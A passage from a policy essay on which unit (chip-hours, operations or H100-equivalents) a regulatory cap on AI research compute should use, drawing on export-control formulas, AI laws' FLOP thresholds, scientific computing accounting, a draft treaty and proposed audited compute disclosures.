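A developer can't simply leave research hours out of the log, because the log has to classify every chip-hour (chips installed multiplied by hours in the week) as research, serving, other work or idle time. Any hour removed from research has to be added to another category, where an auditor can check it against customers' invoices, the cloud provider's bill or the server's power meter. Mislabelling is a more serious risk, particularly for jobs that are both research and serving, such as testing a new model on real customers' requests. Every other basis for counting compute carries the same risk unless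 research has its own building.

Hours also don't measure how much work a developer gets out of each one. DeepSeek's serving system reached about 10% of peak, so there was room to improve. If a developer doubles its agents' throughput with better software, it can do twice the research in the same declared hours.

A count of executed operations would reflect that change. A given model uses the same number of operations per token on an H100 as on a GB300, so a developer that moved its agents to GB300s and ran 25 times as many per chip would declare 25 times as many operations per chip. Hours and H100e-hours by 8-bit rate would rise much less. This is a strong argument for counting operations if a regulator wants to limit the amount of research rather than the hardware behind it.

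Critics usually object that counting operations undercounts memory-limited inference. In DeepSeek's data, decode took 58% of the node-hours but only 39% of the operations by the short formula. An hour of decode would therefore use up less than half as much of a cap as an hour of prefill, even though agents do their writing and reasoning in decode. Defenders of the unit can correctly reply that the cap would still count the tokens accurately, because the hour produced fewer of them, but this assumes that reading a token and writing one are worth the same to research. Cached input makes that assumption harder to defend, since an agent can consult 200,000 tokens of stored context while the short formula counts almost nothing for it.

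A count of operations also depends heavily on the model. If a new design needs half as many active parameters for the same quality of work, the developer can run twice as many agents under the cap. An auditor would also need the parameter count of each internal model, or would have to rely on counters that include recomputation.

Allocated hours are probably the best of the three measures for regular declarations, because the other two can support them. The number of installed chips fixes the total that the hours must add up to. To estimate executed operations without covering every job, an auditor could collect token counts and model sizes for a random sample of research jobs, under confidentiality, and calculate the operations per chip-hour. Erben and colleagues recommend allowing a margin of error for any such figure, since drivers, compilers and chip instructions all affect it. If the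 sample showed that operations per chip-hour had doubled since the last review, the regulator would have good reason to lower the cap on hours.

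## Case histories: export controls, AI laws and shared scientific computing

Whatever unit a research cap uses, the regulator will have to revise it as chips and software change. The United States has rated computers' performance for export control since the Cold War and has replaced its formula more than once. More recently, lawmakers began counting the computing operations used to train AI models. Scientists who share supercomputers have spent decades converting hours on one machine into hours on another.

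### MTOPS and adjusted peak performance

For more than a decade before 2006, US exporters scored a computer by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The full formula appears in the rule that replaced it for computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The exporter first worked out an effective rate *R* for each arithmetic unit from the time it took to add or multiply. The exporter then adjusted that rate for word length, the number of bits in each number:

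theoretical performance (TP) = *R* × *L*, where *L* = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96

With 64-bit numbers, *L* is 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, so each operation counts in full. With 8-bit numbers, *L* is 0.42. The exporter repeated the calculation for every word length the unit supported and kept the highest result, as with TPP today. But the formulas value short numbers very differently. This is how much one operation counts in each, relative to a 64-bit operation:

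| Bit length | CTP | Adjusted peak performance (2006) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.06 |

CTP counts a 4-bit operation as 0.90 of an 8-bit one and TPP counts it as 0.5, while the training experiments suggest 0.6 to 0.7. For 8-bit against 16-bit operations, CTP's ratio of 0.83 is better than TPP's, because 8-bit training loses very little. This is luck, since nobody designed CTP for neural networks, but it shows that an operation's weight needn't fall in strict proportion to its number of bits.

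CTP also discounted every processor after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + *C*₂ × TP₂ + … + *C*ₙ × TPₙ

If the processors shared memory, each coefficient *C* was 0.75. If they didn't, it was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that, with a further reduction for many machines whose links ran slower than 20 megabytes a second. A cluster of 1,000 identical processors with fast links, each with a TP of 1, would score:

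1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 744 × 0.30 = 353

Ten separate clusters of 100 processors would score about 60 each, or 597 in total. The discount makes some sense for judging a single machine, because processors lose time coordinating with one another. It would be a serious flaw in a declared total, because a developer could join its clusters to cut its declaration by about 40%, and joining them would probably also help its research.

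Thresholds in MTOPS went out of date quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The agency, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, was already seeking agreement on 2,000. By 2006, a licence exception let companies share technology for making general-purpose microprocessors of up to 40,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1994 supercomputer threshold. Meanwhile, another control still started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985.

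Congress had also written the unit into a 1997 statute, which required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the CTP level at which exports to certain countries needed a licence. The computer industry and its supporters complained that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

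The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually agreed, describing CTP as difficult to calculate and poor at ranking computers. The formula rated clusters of cheap, widely available processors as highly as vector supercomputers, specialised machines that mattered more for national security. It also counted the short-word operations in the multimedia instructions of ordinary PC chips, which overstated the machines' scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

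Since 1999, people had suggested several replacements, including counting processors and adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula. The Bureau rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or needed even more proprietary data from manufacturers. Counting processors resembles using accelerator-hours, and adding bandwidth resembles bandwidth-based H100e. It is still unclear what counts as one processor, since Nvidia has changed how it counts packages and dies.

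The formula it chose was adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops:

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau based these weights on tests with Linpack, a standard supercomputer benchmark, and on how the two types compared across a range of applications. In effect, it built an assumed utilisation into the unit. The main threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops allowed 0.83 trillion operations per second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on any other.

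A regulator could treat AI systems the same way, with one weight for chips in a 72-GPU rack and another for chips in eight-GPU servers. It could then revise the weights without changing the formula. But a class weight is crude. The Bureau noted that the efficiency of existing systems varied widely, and called 0.3 a rough approximation.

Changing the unit also meant translating old limits into new ones. The 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on the formula and the main control levels together in December 2005. For several limits set by the United States alone, the Bureau found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. This method keeps the limit in the same place for that chip but may move it for others. A regulator that switched a research cap from 16-bit to 8-bit H100e would have the same problem, because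 the switch would more than double the declared total for a fleet of Rubins without changing the total for a fleet of H100s.

APP was easier to calculate than CTP, as intended. Even so, eight months after the rule took effect, an advisory committee of engineers and exporters wrote a 32-page explanation of it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

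The new formula ignored all arithmetic below 64 bits, which now includes nearly everything AI accelerators do. A chip with no 64-bit floating-point hardware, such as Google's TPU, scores zero. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the GB300 at little more than one trillion, so a GB300's APP score is about a fiftieth of an H100's. Counting only 64-bit arithmetic was reasonable in 2006, when officials were mainly worried about scientific and military simulation. The formula became useless for AI because the purpose of the controls changed, and no adjustment for faster hardware could have fixed that.

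APP is still in use, however. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* required exporters of controlled computers to state it in their licence applications, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors. Once a unit appears in forms, laws and datasheets, it can stay in use long after it has lost its main purpose.

### Total processing performance since 2022

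In October 2022, the United States began to require a licence to export AI chips that had both a score of at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and a data transfer rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, but a designer could avoid the rule by lowering either number. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second to make the A800 and later the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to serve its models.

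A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Under the 2025 version of the rule, a data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

The density test stops designers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on a die of 814 square millimetres, a density of 19.4. A quarter-sized H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958 but the same density, so it would stay in the top class. An H100 would have to shrink to about a tenth of its size, with a TPP of 1,583, to fall below both tests.

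A second class covers weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die the same size as the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9. It fell outside the class because its TPP was 32 too low for the first test and its density was 0.3 too low for the second.

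The A800 and the H20 were each reported within about a month of the export rule they were designed to comply with. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which TPP measures. A research cap would create similar incentives, because developers are the chip makers' biggest customers and would want chips that are strong in whatever the unit doesn't measure.

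The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the written rule in January 2026. The Bureau agreed to review sales to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so officials seem to have set the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow.

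A chip now has to stay below both limits to qualify for the easier review. In the mixed fleet from the datasheet comparison, the H100, the H20 and Trainium2 are under both limits, while the GB300, Rubin and TPU v7 are over both. The bandwidth condition doesn't change which of these chips qualify, but it matters for future chips, such as an H20 successor with modest arithmetic performance and 8,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

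A cap needs a single total, so it can't use a pair of thresholds. But it could count each chip at the higher of two H100e ratios, one for 8-bit rate and one for memory bandwidth. The H20 would count as 1.19 H100e instead of 0.15 and Trainium2 as 0.87 instead of 0.66, while the other chips in the fleet would keep their 8-bit ratios. The fleet's week of research would rise modestly, from 2.61 to 2.82 million H100e-hours. A developer that replaced an H100 with 6.7 H20s would declare eight times as much compute, in line with the extra bandwidth. This rule would not address the GB300's far larger advantage in agent work, but it would remove the easiest way around an 8-bit cap.

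The January rule also defines memory bandwidth to cover both memory inside the chip's package and separate memory chips. It excludes remote memory only if the exporter has already counted its traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Without such a definition, a chip maker could move some memory outside the package and leave its bandwidth off the declaration.

Exporters can no longer rely on a datasheet alone. Before each shipment to China under this policy, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the buyer or seller must test a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. The laboratory must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The exporter must also explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to relabel a chip. A research cap would need the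 same independent testing, because a capped developer would also gain by understating its chips' performance.

### TPP as a declared total

The same regulations show that TPP works as a running total as well as a score for one chip. Under the licensing instructions in force in August 2026, applicants had to declare an aggregate TPP for each item they wanted to export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security told them to calculate by adding up the TPP of every chip. An order for 1,000 H100s and 500 GB300s would come to:

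1,000 × 15,832 + 500 × 60,000 = 45.8 million TPP

CTP couldn't have done this, since its discount for extra processors makes the total depend on how they are grouped.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, an exemption for small buyers, was the closest the export rules came to a declaration under a cap. A company outside the restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. The limit applied to everything the company received under the exception from all suppliers. The buyer had to certify that it still had allowance left and notify the Bureau as soon as a delivery used it up. Suppliers had to submit the buyer's certificate and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

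Several suppliers and the buyer would therefore have reported on the same total in one unit, whatever the mix of chips. An official could have added up the suppliers' reports and compared them with the buyer's. The exemption was part of the January 2025 diffusion rule, which also set country quotas measured in TPP. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so regulators learned little about how well such reports would work.

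The January 2026 rule caps the aggregate TPP of a chip exported to China at 50% of the aggregate TPP of that chip received by customers in the United States. Because the comparison covers a single chip model, TPP cancels out, and the limit is the same as one based on the number of chips. The unit would matter only if officials pooled several models.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, uses TPP to limit access to chips abroad. Since 2009, the United States had held that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore go to another country to rent chips it wasn't allowed to import. The new rule is meant to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's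 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, gives the details. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The requirement also applies if an operator later changes what it uses the chips for.

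Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s. On Epoch AI's figures for agent work, 200 GB300s can do as much as 5,000 H100s, so the limit allows more than six times as much of this work on the newer chip. The threshold is also a rate, so it ignores how long the chips are used. On a plain reading, a customer with 800 H100s for a weekend would be over it, while one with 700 for a year would be under it, despite using 160 times as many chip-hours. That may be adequate for export control, where officials want to know whether a customer has access to a large cluster, but a research cap would have to use TPP-hours.

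As of early December 2026, TPP is still the main unit of US chip controls, and memory bandwidth is also used for sales to China. The November rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule. The Bureau is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up data centres to be among the main points of dispute.

### Laws that count operations

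AI laws mostly set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". It also covered any closely networked cluster in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ such operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same phrase and the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model. Neither the order nor SB 53 specifies the precision of the operations.

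For a total of training operations, leaving out the precision does little harm if the law is meant to track what went into the model, since 8-bit training is close to lossless. Measured in chip time, however, the threshold falls steeply as precision drops. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes:

- 70 million hours on H100s at 16 bits
- 35 million hours on H100s at 8 bits
- 2 million hours on Rubins at 4 bits

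The last figure assumes that every operation runs at 4 bits, which no large training run has done, but a developer does now become subject to the law after using far less chip time.

The order's cluster threshold was more ambiguous, because a chip's theoretical maximum depends directly on precision. The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations a second is:

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
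|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | none |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

At 8-bit precision, 60,000 H100s would have been well over the threshold, and at 16-bit precision well under it. The words "theoretical maximum" suggest using the fastest format, but the order didn't specify the format or whether to use the sparse rate. The export rule's technical notes specify both, and any cap on a rate of operations needs similar notes.

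Including integers stops developers from escaping the rule by training in an integer format. Read literally, though, the phrase also covers the integer arithmetic chips use to track memory addresses, which has nothing to do with training and which no standard formula counts. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It defines these as operations on floating-point numbers, so a training run in 8-bit integers would arguably not count toward the threshold at all.

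The laws also differ in which compute they count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. The preamble to the AI Act also includes generating synthetic training data. A cap on research compute would have to go further and include failed experiments.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give developers two methods for calculating compute. The hardware-based method multiplies chip time by peak rate and average utilisation. The architecture-based method uses the formula 6*ND*, which suits standard dense transformers. Numerical precision affects the calculation only through the peak rate, so a developer that used the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run would double its total. The total counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

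Developers can use other methods if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. This is a sensible allowance for a threshold that separates models differing by factors of ten. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the true number could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, but few models will be that close to it.

Under a research cap, the same allowance for error would be far too generous. If research may take 15% of a developer's compute, a declaration of 15% could mean anything from 10.5% to 19.5%. The errors wouldn't average out, because a developer choosing between two defensible methods would choose the one that gave the lower result. A regulator could require each developer to declare the highest figure within its own margin of error. A developer with better records could then use more of its 15%.

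All these thresholds will need updating. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new act of parliament. In California, a state agency must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The European arrangement seems better suited to a research cap, which might need a new number every year. It also keeps the counting formulas in guidelines, which officials can correct more easily than a statute.

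### Service units on shared supercomputers

Academic researchers in the United States apply for time on supercomputers that the National Science Foundation funds. The machines differ in speed, so an hour on one isn't equivalent to an hour on another. Until 2022, the national programmes TeraGrid and then XSEDE therefore granted time in a common service unit. Each computing centre measured use in its own local unit, usually a core-hour or a node-hour, and the programme converted it with a factor from the Linpack benchmark. One service unit was an hour on one processor of TeraGrid's first cluster, which dated from the early 2000s.

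If a newer machine ran Linpack five times as fast per core as that cluster, each core-hour on it would count as five units. The original cluster went out of service long before the unit did. H100-equivalents could also outlast the H100, because the reference machine doesn't have to stay in use, or even exist, as long as its score stays fixed.

However, Linpack mostly measures 64-bit arithmetic. A researcher whose program spent its time waiting for memory was charged for arithmetic speed the program couldn't use, and so had good reason to look for a machine with fast memory and a low conversion factor. The H20 would offer the same opportunity under an 8-bit cap. On a shared supercomputer this did little harm, because at worst a researcher got more work done per unit charged.

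ACCESS, the programme that succeeded XSEDE, grants researchers general credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines at published rates. A regulator could likewise state a cap in credits and publish a dated exchange rate for each type of chip. It could then correct a bad rate without reopening the cap.

### The physics grid's benchmarks

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces more data than one institution can process. About 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries share the work through the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid. They buy different processors in different years, so they need a common unit to agree on how much computing each will contribute.

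From 2009 that unit was HEP-SPEC06. It used seven C++ programs from SPEC CPU2006, a commercial suite for testing processors, with one copy running on each core. At the time, the programs' speed rose and fell with that of the physicists' own software, although none of them was a physics program from the collider. The match got worse over the next decade because processors changed, the experiments rewrote their code, and sites still compiled the benchmark for 32 bits although the physics software had moved to 64. SPEC retired the suite in 2018. SPEC CPU2017, the obvious replacement, behaved so much like the old suite that it offered little improvement.

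The physicists instead built a benchmark out of their own work. HEPscore23, which the grid adopted in April 2023, consists of seven real workloads from five experiments, such as simulating collisions and reconstructing the paths of particles. Each workload comes in a software container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run, so every site tests the same version. The benchmark measures how many collision events a server processes per second in each workload, divides by the result for a reference server, and takes the geometric mean:

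score = *k* × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₇)^(1/7)

Here *r*₁ to *r*₇ are the seven ratios, and *k* is a constant that gives the reference server the same score it had in HEP-SPEC06. The centres could therefore keep the old scores for machines they already owned and test only new ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same method to translate its limits in 2006, with one machine as the reference point. The method worked more smoothly for the grid because the two benchmarks still roughly agreed on most of its processors.

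The geometric mean is useful because it gives the same comparison between two machines whichever machine is the reference. Suppose a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s in training and 25 in agent work, and a regulator wants one figure. With the H100 as the reference, the ordinary average is 13.75. With the GB300 as the reference, the H100 is worth 0.4 and 0.04, which average 0.22, so a GB300 is worth 4.5 H100s. The geometric mean gives 7.9 in both cases.

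But 7.9 would be wrong by a factor of about three for both training and agents, too high for one and too low for the other. An average works for the grid because its workloads are fairly similar and every large site runs a mixture of them. An AI developer could run its agents on GB300s and its training on older chips, and its declared total would then be too low for both. A benchmark unit for AI would therefore need at least two scores for each system, even though this brings back the problem of labelling jobs honestly.

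Because HEPscore23 uses fixed software, it can't reflect later improvements in the experiments' programs, and the grid will need a new benchmark once those programs have changed enough. A score under a later version would be a different unit, as the "23" in the name indicates. The physicists also had an easier task than an AI regulator would. HEPscore23 doesn't cover GPUs, and the experiments had already adapted much of their code to the two main processor families, the one used by Intel and AMD and the one designed by Arm. A regulator would have to compare chips such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, which each need their own low-level programs to run a model well.

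### Pledges, use and the incentive to under-report

Each year, the grid's sites and the agencies that fund them pledge capacity to the experiments, and a review board compares the pledges with the experiments' needs. Sites separately report how much work they did. Their batch systems record how long each job ran and on how many cores, and the accounting system multiplies the core-hours by the benchmark score per core. On a server with a score of 1,000 and room for 64 single-core jobs, each core counts for 15.625. A job that holds eight cores for ten hours would come to 1,250 HEPscore23-hours.

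Pledges and use are measured in the same unit, so anyone can check one against the other. A site that pledges a capacity of 100,000 can deliver at most 72 million HEPscore23-hours in a 30-day month. If it reports 80 million, it either ran machines beyond its pledge or used the wrong scores. If it reports 40 million, the physicists running the experiments can ask what happened to the rest. A research declaration could work in the same way, with installed H100e setting the maximum number of H100e-hours that can be allocated. The grid has run such a system for years across dozens of countries, which is good evidence that the bookkeeping is feasible.

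The grid's experience is much weaker evidence that declarations would be honest. A grid site wants credit for its contribution, so it is tempted to report too much. The experiments can catch this fairly easily, because they run their own jobs on the site's machines and see how many events come back. A capped developer would want to report too little. It could leave out hours, which an auditor would then have to find, or run the benchmark with poor settings to get a low score for its chips. Outsiders don't run jobs on its research cluster, so they wouldn't notice that the chips were faster than their official ratio implied.

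Exporters are a closer comparison, because they too benefit from a low score. The export rules deal with this partly by using the manufacturer's advertising. The 2006 rules scored a processor as if its units worked in parallel if the maker claimed so in a manual or brochure. Today, TPP uses the highest rate that the maker claims. A company that understated its chips' performance to the government would have to understate it to customers as well, and would lose sales. This works well for Nvidia and AMD, but a developer that designs chips only for its own use has no chip sales to lose. For those chips, the independent laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule are a better model.

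## Draft agreements and pacing proposals: how they write the unit into the rule

The units in the export rules and the physics grid were refined over years of use. The units in proposals to slow AI development have not been tested this way, so the best way to judge them is to apply the proposals' wording to real chips.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft restricts AI research by topic and doesn't cap the compute used for it. Its rules count both operations and chips, so it defines a unit for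 each.

An operation counts either as its 16-bit equivalent or as one operation in the format used, whichever is higher. If an operation at *b* bits equals *b*/16 of a 16-bit one, which is the natural reading, the rule is:

counted FLOP = operations × max(1, *b*/16)

A 32-bit operation counts as two, and a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit operation counts as one, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 4 bits. If a 4-bit operation in training is worth 0.6 to 0.7 of an 8-bit one, a run done entirely at 4 bits would reach the ban after the equivalent of only 6 to 7 × 10²³ 8-bit operations.

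For chips, the draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second "or" a TPP of 15,824. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is 15,824 trillion operations a second or a TPP of 253,184, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The same rule applies to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The number 15,824 is therefore both the TPP of one chip (989 times 16 bits) and the cluster limit in trillions of operations a second (989 times 16 chips), and someone checking a cluster could easily confuse the two.

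The next table shows the largest number of each chip that could stay unmonitored under each test, using the datasheet figures from the mixed fleet and the highest TPP at any precision.

| Chip | By 16-bit rate | By TPP | By memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
| GB300 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Rubin | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| TPU v7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trainium2 | 23 | 23 | 13 |

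The two arithmetic definitions agree for the older chips but not for the GB300 and Rubin, whose speed rises more than proportionally as precision falls. Scher and colleagues define a cluster's capacity as the sum of its chips' TPP, which suggests that TPP should prevail, but they don't specify which TPP to use when a chip has several. Rubin's is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8, so the draft could be read as allowing either three Rubins or one. US export rules use the highest value, and the draft could do the same.

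Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8 bits and half their peak rate, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They chose the cluster limit partly so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. One Rubin running at 4 bits and half its peak rate would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.8 years, about as long as the 16 H100s would take. Three Rubins would take seven months.

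At 8 bits, the H100's datasheet rate gives a TPP of 15,832, so 16 H100s total 253,312, slightly over the limit. Read strictly, the rule would require monitoring of two ordinary eight-GPU servers because of a rounding difference. Any rule that sets its limit exactly at a common configuration needs a tolerance or a fixed official score for the chip.

### What the memory test catches

The memory test is meant to prevent distributed training, in which someone could spread a training run over many sites, keep each below the limit, and exchange results over ordinary connections. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so a site's memory limits how large the model can be. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Without the memory test, a site could have 106 H20s with a total of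 10,176 GB, enough for about 640 billion parameters.

The test also limits H200s. Sixteen of them match sixteen H100s in arithmetic speed but have 2,256 GB of memory, so only nine could stay unmonitored.

Agents also need memory. An unmonitored cluster with 1,280 GB could run DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits and have about 480 GB left for the agents' contexts. The draft permits this because it allows inference on existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than operations per second, which is reasonable for a treaty about training but would be a poor assumption for a cap on research agents.

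The memory test measures how much memory a cluster has, but not how fast the memory is. Some chips can read their memory extremely quickly because it sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, but they have so little of it that they would barely count toward the total.

### Counting and revising under the treaty

The total also depends on which chips the draft adds together. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone connects them to work on the same job. A developer therefore can't avoid monitoring by splitting a cluster between two buildings if the chips still work together.

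Governments would submit a register of their covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the links between chips. These details are enough to recalculate a country's capacity in any unit based on hardware, including one that distinguishes a 72-GPU rack from an eight-GPU server. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

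A technical body would propose changes to the definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them. The vetoes would make conversion ratios hard to revise. If new benchmarks showed that the H20 should have a higher ratio, the revision would raise China's declared total, and China would have good reason to veto it.

If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change some parts of the rule, including the FLOP thresholds and the size of a covered cluster, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. This power doesn't cover the definition of an H100-equivalent. To deal quickly with one undercounted chip, the head might therefore have to lower the cluster limit for every chip, perhaps from 16 H100-equivalents to the 8 that Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision.

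### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals for international agreements. Four are the draft treaty, Baker and colleagues' methods of compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's list of verification mechanisms, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues. The other four are by Aguirre; Al Ramiah and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues; and Wasil and colleagues. Only some of the eight set a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can be in total FLOP, FLOP/s or another measure such as TPP.

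The policies themselves give a better idea of the units each proposal would need. Four of the policies in the comparison require someone to count compute:

| Proposal | Register of chip locations | Reports of compute use | Limits on a chip's FLOP rate or precision | Caps on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | yes | yes | yes | no |
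| Baker and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Miotti and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Aguirre | yes | yes | no | no |
| Harack and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Wasil and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |

A register can list chips by type and leave conversion to a common unit for later, so seven of the eight proposals could begin without an agreed unit. A limit on a chip's speed must be set in FLOP/s at a stated precision. Five proposals include reports of use, the policy closest to a declaration of research compute, and these must give the amount used over a period, in hours or operations.

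The choice of unit also affects what an inspector may be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest facility that satellites reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Artificial Analysis' results for agents per chip and per megawatt imply that a GB300 draws about 1.7 times as much power as an H200. If an H100 draws as much as an H200, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 5,700 GB300s. These equal about 14,500 H100-equivalents by 8-bit rate, but over 140,000 if each counts as 25 H100s. Sites below a detection limit that sounds adequate in H100-equivalents could therefore run a very large number of research agents.

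### Disclosures of compute allocation

The domestic proposals of 2026 are closer to a research cap. They centre on audited reports, which Lifland calls Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Dean and Larsen work out the procedure in more detail.

The company first logs every job in accelerator-hours, with the chip type and the time window. For inference, the log also records the model and the number of tokens, so an auditor who knew the model's size could calculate the number of operations from that entry. For training runs and experiments, the log records the code and datasets instead, so hours would be much easier to use than operations.

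The company then converts the hours to a common unit. Dean and Larsen give H100-equivalents as an example. The company decides which jobs count as advancing AI capabilities, and estimates idle compute separately. The published report includes each category's share, the conversion ratios, the method, and the estimated error.

The report also describes auditing a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities research, chosen in proportion to their compute. The choice of unit affects how likely this check is to catch a mislabelled project. Suppose one mislabelled project runs on GB300s and uses 2% of the accelerator-hours in that category, while everything else runs on H100s. If the auditor draws 30 times in proportion to accelerator-hours, the chance of missing the project is 55%. With 8-bit H100e, the project's share is 4.9% and the chance of missing it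 falls to 22%. If a GB300 counts as 25 H100s, the share is 34% and the auditor would almost certainly find it.

Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even if the company is trying to cheat. The choice of unit can change the disclosed figure by far more than that.

### A percentage still needs a unit

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. But how much research the cap allows depends on the unit, and converting between chips by benchmark results can change that amount far more than converting by datasheet specifications. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in constant use, with 8,500 H100s serving customers and 1,500 GB300s, or 15% of the total, doing research.

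By accelerator-hours, research takes:

1,500 ÷ (8,500 + 1,500) = 15%

By 8-bit rate, a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100e:

1,500 × 2.53 = 3,795

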